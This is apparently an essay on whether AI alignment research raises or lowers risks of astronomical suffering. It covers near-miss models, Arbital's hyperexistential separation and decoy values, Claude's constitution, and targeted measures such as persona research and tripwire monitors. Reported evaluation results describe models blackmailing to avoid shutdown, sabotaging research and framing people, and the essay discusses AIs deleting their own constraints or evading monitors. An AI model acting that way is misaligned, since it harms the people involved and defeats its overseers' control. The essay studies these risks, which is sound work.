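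Byrnes, however, thinks d is close to zero because developers will get from a wide miss to a near miss without help. In that case, alignment work lowers suffering whenever N is greater than A.

St. Jules isn't convinced that d is small or that N is greater than A. If a fully aligned AI created so many beings that A was 150, the work would add 0.5 even with d at zero. Tomasik's second reservation, that some near-miss AIs would create less suffering than an aligned one, also supports the doubt about N. St. Jules would object to using single figures too. If d could reasonably be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.02, we don't know whether the work raises or lowers suffering, and picking a number in the middle hides this.

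The arguments about indifferent AI concern W, the amount of suffering in a wide miss. If W were 60 units instead of 10, alignment work would lower expected suffering by 0.19 even with d at 0.02.

The narrowness argument concerns N, an average over all near misses. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 near misses contain 10 units of suffering, no more than a wide miss. The average still reaches 100 if the remaining one contains about 90,000 units.

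The model leaves out work that makes near misses less bad without changing how likely they are. Some of the research that Byrnes considers plainly good, such as studying how to limit the damage from a sign error, could help in this way even if he is wrong about d.

### Gloor's verdict

In 2018 Gloor judged alignment work "(probably) positive" for downside-focused people, with high variance. He expected the field to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they try hard to avoid them. He didn't derive this from estimates of the quantities in the model, so it is best read as an informed judgement.

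In its later guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk is less favorable to alignment work. It describes solving alignment as neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI, although it agrees that an unaligned AI might be especially willing to start destructive conflicts. Gloor has since argued that the choice of projects matters more than whether alignment work as a whole raises or lowers s-risks.

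His 2018 optimism depended partly on how he expected researchers to behave. He thought many would prefer designs with several layers of protection, because that is a sensible approach to any unfamiliar, complex problem. He expected some to deliberately look for methods that fail gracefully, either because they cared about suffering themselves or to cooperate with people who did. He also thought it very important that early and possibly flawed AI systems not try to represent human values in full.

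He also assumed that the field would not come under strong pressure from a belief that very powerful AI was close. He thought that under such pressure, people hoping for utopia and people mainly trying to avoid the worst might disagree more about what to work on. He wrote this before GPT-2 existed, and safety researchers feel that pressure far more now.

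## Choosing alignment projects that stay far from the worst outcomes

Alignment projects differ greatly in how badly they could fail. A sign error could make an AI that knows everything people value do horrific things, whereas an AI with a faulty off switch is about as dangerous as one with no off switch. Someone who fears near misses can therefore ask which alignment work to support without first settling whether the whole field raises or lowers expected suffering.

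### Hyperexistential separation

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* gives a detailed version of this advice. It defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Hyperexistential separation is the principle that it should take many errors to turn an AI's design into one that would produce such an outcome.

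An AI that maximizes an exact copy of human values, V, violates this principle because it is almost the same program as an AI that maximizes −V. Having the copy also makes threats against the AI more dangerous, since the most effective threat is to bring about the outcome that V ranks lowest.

Engineers don't usually demand this much distance from failure. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that gets −34, and its makers just try to prevent the error. Arbital's contributors accept that developers may have to treat extinction the same way, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if someone removed its internal limits. But most simple goals would lead an AI to kill everyone, and so few designs would do anything worse that developers may be able to stay well away from all of them.

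### Why a decoy doesn't work

One apparent fix is to give the AI values under which the worst outcome is harmless. Developers replace V with U = V + W, where W assigns an enormous penalty to some meaningless event. In Arbital's example, the event is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular long number on it, which nobody would write by accident.

Suppose a given amount of matter could lower V by 1 if an AI used it to cause suffering, or lower W by 10 if the AI used it to make these papers. An AI with the sign of U flipped would try to minimize U, so it would fill the universe with paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to print the papers rather than to torture anyone.

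The decoy can fail while the AI is still working properly. The AI wants the papers never to exist, and it can see that nobody would have any reason to print them if W did not make them so terrible. It can therefore protect itself by building a successor without W. The worst outcome by the successor's values is then the worst outcome by ours.

Arbital also considers a decoy event that would sometimes happen anyway, so deleting W would not prevent it. The penalty is then hard to set, because it has to be large enough that a flipped AI would prefer the decoy to torture, yet a working AI should spend only a little effort preventing the event. Both might be possible if the event is very easy to prevent.

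### Leaving the worst outcomes out

Arbital's deeper solution is to leave V out of the first powerful AIs. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid affecting anything else unless its operators had approved the effect. Because it avoids side effects in general, nobody has to describe the worst ones to it. Flipping the sign of its goals could still cause a disaster, but the AI would not be aiming specifically for anything worse than a universe full of paperclips.

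Staying far from the worst outcomes rules out an early project to make an AI learn all human values, because an AI that can work out those values (V) can also work out their opposite (−V). The AI could still learn from examples that people label. Arbital suggests that the labelers use a single "bad" label for death and everything worse than death, so that the AI can't learn the difference from the labels.

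OpenAI's accident with GPT-2 gives some idea of the benefit and drawback of a coarse label. If the labelers had rated sexually explicit text no lower than dull text, the inverted training would not have favored explicit text over dull text, but correct training would not have discouraged explicit text any more than dull text.

An unsigned comment on the Arbital page raises the same problem at much higher stakes. An AI that had to choose between human extinction and something worse would have no preference, and it would not help a severely ill person who was begging to die. This is a serious drawback for suffering-focused people, who would badly want the AI to choose extinction over astronomical suffering. It matters less while human operators can still make the choice, and most in an emergency that moves too fast for them or after they have lost control.

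Another commenter doubts that an AI can learn values without learning disvalues. To learn whether someone values a cheeseburger, it has to compare having one with not having one, and to learn whether they value being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain. The single label partly answers this objection, because an AI could learn a lot about ordinary preferences from labels that don't distinguish among outcomes worse than death. But a capable AI, like a person, could guess what people think of severe pain from how much they dislike mild pain.

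### What language models already know

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including plenty about torture, war and hell. Nobody can keep information about what people dread out of such models, so the strict form of Arbital's advice can't be applied to them.

A weaker form may still be useful, in which developers keep fine distinctions between terrible outcomes out of the rewards that shape a model's behaviour, even though the model has read about all of them. A model can know what people fear without having goals that refer to it, just as a novelist can describe torture without wanting it. Emergent misalignment suggests this protection would be fragile, since models became hostile even though nobody had rewarded hostility.

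### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has taken almost the opposite approach with its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. One reason is that a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their emotions, even when that doesn't serve the person, may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

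But Anthropic does not rely on having got the values right. When the two conflict, Claude should generally put human oversight ahead of ethics. It should not undermine people with proper authority to stop or correct it, even if it is confident that they are wrong. Askell and colleagues explain that training is still far from perfect, so any version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views.

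Training a model to accept correction should help more with some near misses than with others. If a model has a slightly wrong idea of happiness, as in MisconfiguredMinds, but still accepts correction, people can stop it once they notice. A sign flip is harder to guard against. The same training is supposed to produce both the model's values and its acceptance of oversight, so an error that inverted one might invert the other. Arbital's limited AI would be less dangerous after such an error because it would have no detailed picture of human values to invert.

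Anthropic has published some evidence on how well it can teach values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Further training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers in the examples also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

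A set of conversations in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice did equally well, though it was one twenty-eighth as large and much less like the test. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

These results count against the simplest version of the near-miss worry, which is that teaching a model more about human values makes it behave worse. But they measure how often models fail, while the near-miss argument depends on how bad the rare worst failures are. A model that fails 3% of the time could still cause more harm than one that fails 22% of the time. Blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown is also weak evidence of inverted values, since an AI with almost any goal might do it. A more direct test would apply the same harmful fine-tuning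 or inverted reward to two models, one trained on the constitution and one not, and compare how harmful they became.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from text about AIs, much of it science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. Their stories about decent AIs were meant to change that fallback. This may be as close as developers can get to hyperexistential separation with a language model, since they can't remove what it has learned about fictional villains but can make it less likely to act like one in situations its safety training doesn't cover.

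### Worst-case AI safety

Worst-case AI safety aims to prevent the outcomes with the most suffering even if alignment fails. In *Suffering focused AI safety*, Gloor proposed that researchers first solve the problems that could cause the worst near misses, so that further progress on alignment would be less likely to lead to one. He also suggested giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check.

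A modest goal isn't automatically safe, though. Gloor pointed out in the same paper that an AI whose only goal was to protect a single paperclip might cause more suffering than a paperclip maximizer. The maximizer would turn nearly everything into paperclips, leaving little room for other computation. The protector could use a galaxy's worth of computers to run simulations that made its one paperclip slightly safer, and some of those simulations might suffer. A backup goal therefore needs a limit on the resources the AI may use to pursue it.

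Tobias Baumann, a researcher on s-risks, collected more ideas in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. Developers could train a separate network to detect actions that would cause great suffering and shut the system down. They could require an AI to ask permission before creating sentient beings, or give it a fake chance to gain power by extortion and shut it down if it tries. They could also test advanced AIs in environments that don't require them to model other minds, because an AI that models minds in detail might create minds that suffer, or might learn to extort people.

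Baumann warned that many or perhaps all of these ideas might be infeasible. An AI would by default have an incentive to remove any constraint that interfered with its goals, and a superintelligent one might recognise every trap.

Some of his ideas also conflict with Arbital's advice. Putting a rule against suffering in an AI's goals gives the AI a description of suffering that an error could invert. A separate monitor that can only stop the system is safer. If an error reverses the monitor's judgments, it will block harmless actions and let harmful ones through, but it won't make the AI seek suffering.

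Corrigible AIs, which let people correct them or shut them down, appeal to people on both sides of the near-miss debate. So do low-impact AIs, which avoid changing more than their task requires. People who fear extinction like them because developers could fix a mistake before it became permanent. People focused on preventing suffering also like them because neither kind of AI needs a full description of human values.

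In 2016, Gloor nevertheless listed whether corrigibility would reduce s-risks as an open question. One reason for doubt is that whoever controls a corrigible AI can change what it does, and that person might be cruel. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide recommends that AI companies improve security against hackers and strengthen internal checks and balances, which would make it less likely that such a person gains control.

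### Gloor's case for a package

In 2023 Gloor argued that people concerned about s-risks should worry less about whether alignment research as a whole helps or harms. Like Byrnes, he thought AI companies would try to align their systems anyway, which makes it hard to say what the research changes. He also expected its net effect on s-risks to be smaller than that of work aimed directly at them, because the effect is indirect and could go either way. People with different values could therefore support combining alignment research with measures targeted at s-risks, in a package that pursues successful alignment and reduces s-risks overall.

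An effect can be large even if we don't know whether it is good or bad. Suppose alignment research is equally likely to lower expected suffering by 10 units or raise it by 10, and targeted measures lower it by 2. Doing both lowers suffering by 2 units on average, but has an even chance of raising it by 8. Someone willing to average over the two cases would accept that. St. Jules, who doubts that anyone can put odds on the two cases, would accept it only if the targeted measures were strong enough to cancel the harm in the bad one.

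The package is also a compromise. If targeted work has the larger effect, a donor who cares only about suffering should fund only that work. They would have reason to support the rest of the package if they also cared about utopia or wanted to cooperate with people who do.

Gloor accepted that his argument assumes targeted measures will work reasonably well when needed. He was not sure they were practical yet, because designing them requires some idea of what very powerful AI will look like. He thought alignment researchers were best placed to notice when such measures became practical, and encouraged those who like thinking about the big picture to watch for this.

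### How well targeted measures work so far

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has begun to test some targeted measures on existing models. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains that if AIs end up misaligned, CLR's researchers would rather they be indifferent than malicious. The researchers study personas, which are sets of traits that tend to go together in a model's training text, and they are most concerned about traits such as sadism and spite. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* says this part of its research is now narrowing to malevolent personas.

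Its researchers helped develop inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait to the training examples, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. In one simple experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English without it, but still wrote in capitals. The instruction probably already accounted for the Spanish, so training changed the model's general habits less. The technique also reduced emergent misalignment.

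Later papers listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describe the technique's drawbacks. Prompts that resemble the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, and the desired trait can become weaker in normal use. Rewording the instruction during training helped restore the desired trait but also brought back more of the unwanted one. A newer version of the technique instead trains the model on clearly safe examples under a variety of ordinary prompts. This reduced the unwanted trait to about the level of a model trained on clean data, even when only 5% of the examples were known to be safe.

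So targeted measures can change the traits they aim at, and researchers can find and partly repair the side effects. These results concern the behaviour of present language models and are far from showing that such measures would prevent astronomical suffering. But unlike most claims about s-risks, they come from tests that could have failed.

CLR's other main project concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AIs bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. One example works much like Arbital's decoy. An AI that cares about people arranges to give in to threats against something harmless exactly as readily as to threats against people. A rival then loses nothing by threatening the harmless thing instead, and nobody gets hurt if it carries out the threat. The AI only has to treat both kinds of threat the same way, which doesn't require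 it to dislike the substitute, so it may have no reason to delete the arrangement, whereas it would delete W.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) expects that advanced AIs will probably use such methods without being told to, but its researchers worry that someone might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from ever changing its values without human approval, and then a war might leave no humans to approve a harmless substitute. CLR says a lack of staff limits progress on this project. Six of its eight summer fellows in 2026 worked on personas and only one on safe Pareto improvements.

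### What this means for a researcher

A researcher who finds the near-miss argument convincing should be wary of projects that try to give an AI a complete account of human values. Corrigibility, low-impact AI and checks for inverted rewards are better choices. Before joining any project, the researcher should also ask what the finished system would do if its objective were reversed, or slightly wrong in a way nobody noticed.

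Byrnes thinks developers will get close to human values even if alignment research makes no further progress. Someone who agrees has good reason to do mainstream alignment research, including research on teaching values. They should still want protection against sign errors, because they expect near misses by default.

On Gloor's view, skills matter more. An alignment researcher who understands how models generalise could study malicious personas without changing fields, while someone trained in game theory might do more good working on bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risks and s-risks, which would make this work a reasonable choice on any of these views.

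Views on near-miss risk differ most over work like Anthropic's constitution. Byrnes's argument supports it if it brings models closer to what people want. Gloor's supports it when combined with strong measures against the worst failures. Someone mainly worried about near misses would first want to know what happens to a model trained this way when something inverts its goals.
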